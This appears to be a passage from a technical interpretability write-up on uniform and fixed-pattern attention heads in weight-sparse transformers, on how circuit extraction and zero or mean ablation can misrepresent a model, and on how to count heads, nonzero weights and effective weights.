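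In Dong and colleagues' experiments, a model in which every head had fixed attention failed at lookup. Li and colleagues' model probably did better because three quarters of its heads could still select tokens by content. It isn't clear why fixing attention in the remaining quarter helped.

These results support distinguishing uniform and fixed-pattern heads from removed ones, but they don't show how much such heads contribute in weight-sparse models. Li and colleagues chose heads whose attention was already steady and left all their value and output weights in place, whereas a sparse head that has lost its query-key weights may have only a few value and output weights left.

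### When circuit extraction makes a head uniform

A head can also look degenerate because of how researchers extract a circuit. In the replication on natural-language text, the task is to continue prompts such as "when Rita went to the shop," with "she" or "he". The extracted circuit keeps only two value channels of the head that attends to names, so the head's attention is uniform in that circuit.

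A head can be uniform in an extracted circuit even though its query and key weights are intact in the full model. Researchers therefore need to count degenerate heads from the full model's weights, not from its extracted circuits.

The replication found other signs that circuits can misrepresent the model they come from:

- **A nonsense task.** The author changed the correct answers so that the model had to predict "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Extraction still found a circuit of about 30 nodes (single channels or neurons) with over 95% accuracy. The real pronoun task needed about 10.
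- **Changed roles.** One channel was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the circuit. Another indicated the gender of the first name in the circuit, but its value at the last token didn't depend on that name in the full model.
- **Different behaviour on new prompts.** In a task with two names, the pronoun had to match the first. The extraction used only prompts in which the names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The author ran the extraction 100 times and kept the 77 circuits that performed well. Many of them failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, although the full model was right 81% of the time.

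Normalisation may help such circuits succeed. Deleting most of a model makes the residual stream smaller, so the final normalisation amplifies what remains. This could compensate for the dilution caused by uniform attention. With the normalisation kept at its original scale, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. But keeping the original scale didn't consistently make circuits more faithful. Circuits from a larger model generalised better to same-gender prompts, while those from a smaller model generalised worse.

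### Zero ablation and mean ablation

The replication deletes a channel by setting it to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues freeze it at its mean. For a head's output, mean ablation is closer to the removal test, because replacing the output with its mean is the same as deleting the head and adding that mean to the output bias. If this changes nothing for any text, the head counts as removed. Zero ablation also removes the constant, so a head that only writes a constant can look important.

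For queries and keys, the choice affects which circuits the extraction finds, because the method favours small circuits and counts queries and keys as separate nodes. Content-based attention through one channel pair takes two nodes under zero ablation but may take only one under mean ablation, because the key channel can still work when the query is frozen at its mean. In a circuit of about 10 nodes, one or two extra nodes are enough to strongly favour uniform attention. Gao and colleagues say in retrospect that they should have kept or deleted each query-key pair together.

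Mean ablation can still create artificial uniform heads. If a circuit leaves out all of a head's query and key channels, every token gets the same average key, so the head attends uniformly under an ordinary softmax.

Averages can also be unrealistic. If a channel is 4 at a quarter of tokens and 0 elsewhere, its average is 1, a value it never takes in practice. This is one of three objections to mean ablation in work on causal scrubbing, a stricter test that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022. Gao and colleagues respond to each:

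- **It creates unrealistic activations.** They argue that this matters only if the circuit depends on the deleted parts, and that unrealistic activations should hurt performance much more often than they help.
- **It has unpredictable effects on performance.** They expect this to make the results noisier and circuits look worse on average, not better.
- **It removes variation that the model may need.** To make this less likely, they also deleted the circuit and kept the rest of the model. Performance on the task collapsed, which shows that the circuit is necessary.

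They also argue that mean ablation finds more complete circuits than activation patching, which swaps activations between two similar prompts. In one of their tasks, both prompts in a pair contain the same variable name, so patching misses the part of the circuit that copies the name.

The nonsense task weakens the first two replies. Extraction searches a huge number of channel combinations for one that performs well, rather than deleting channels at random, so it can find the unusual cases in which unrealistic activations help. However, the replication used zero ablation, so this isn't direct evidence against mean ablation. Its author suspects that mean ablation would have produced more faithful circuits but needed about 100 nodes for the pronoun task.

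The necessity check might not reveal a missing attention pattern. Deleting the two value channels in the pronoun circuit would probably stop the full model from choosing the right pronoun, even though the circuit leaves out how the model finds the name. A more direct check is to make only this head's attention uniform in the full model. If the model then gets more pronouns wrong, the circuit is missing something important.

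### What to count

How much of a model counts as removed also depends on the unit of measurement. Take a layer with 128 heads of 16 channels each, a width of 2048 and a density of 0.001. Suppose that four heads have no output weights and six others have no query weights or query biases, and that the layer has no sinks or activation cut-off. Ignoring channels in other heads that have weights on only one side, the counts are approximately:

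| | Original layer | After deleting the silent heads | After also merging the uniform heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 128 | 124 | 119 |
| Nonzero weights | 16,800 | 16,400 | 16,200 |
| Effective weights | 16,200 | 16,200 | 16,200 |

The last column counts the six uniform heads as one averaging operation, however many channels it needs, and omits their key weights, which have no effect. All three versions of the layer compute the same function, but the number of effective weights is the only count that is the same for all of them.

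Counting heads is useful for describing what a model does, because researchers usually explain attention one head at a time. The count after deletion and merging is the most informative, since it is the number of distinct attention operations. But a head with one working channel counts as much as a head with 16.

**Counting nonzero weights** is easy, requires no judgement about what each weight does, and measures the quantity that top-k masking controls. Gao and colleagues measure circuit size in a similar way, by counting edges, which are the nonzero weights that connect a circuit's nodes. This measure leaves out uniform attention. Their simplified bracket-counting circuit has seven nodes and four edges, and averaging over the context adds to neither count. That may be reasonable, since an average is easy to understand, but a circuit can then appear simpler just because the extraction discarded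 a head's queries and keys.

**Counting effective weights** is the fairest way to compare the sparsity of two models, because useless weights don't make a model look denser than it is. It is also the hardest count to get right, since biases, sinks and the activation cut-off can make an apparently useless weight matter. Degenerate heads may account for only a small part of the difference between the effective and nonzero counts. In the example, they have about 600 useless weights, but if the weights in a layer of this density were placed at random, about 13% of them, or roughly 2,200, would be in channels with no weights on the other side.

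Researchers who care about speed could measure computing time instead. In Li and colleagues' 124-million-parameter models, fixing 25% of the heads made each training update 5.3% faster at a context of 4,096 tokens, while deleting them made it 11.5% faster, so by this measure a fixed head was almost half removed. At 16,384 tokens, the savings were 2.5% and 17.0%, so a fixed head was only about 15% removed. A head with a general fixed pattern still has to combine every token with all earlier ones, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. A uniform head could take much less, because a running mean needs only one update per token.

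Counting nearly degenerate heads requires a threshold as well as a unit of counting. Farrugia-Roberts asks how few hidden units a tanh network would need if every weight could change by a small amount. Finding the exact answer is NP-hard, so an efficient exact method probably doesn't exist, but a fast method gives an upper bound. The hard part is deciding which similar units to group. Deciding which nearly uniform heads to merge could be hard for the same reason, and two reasonable methods could give different counts for the same model.
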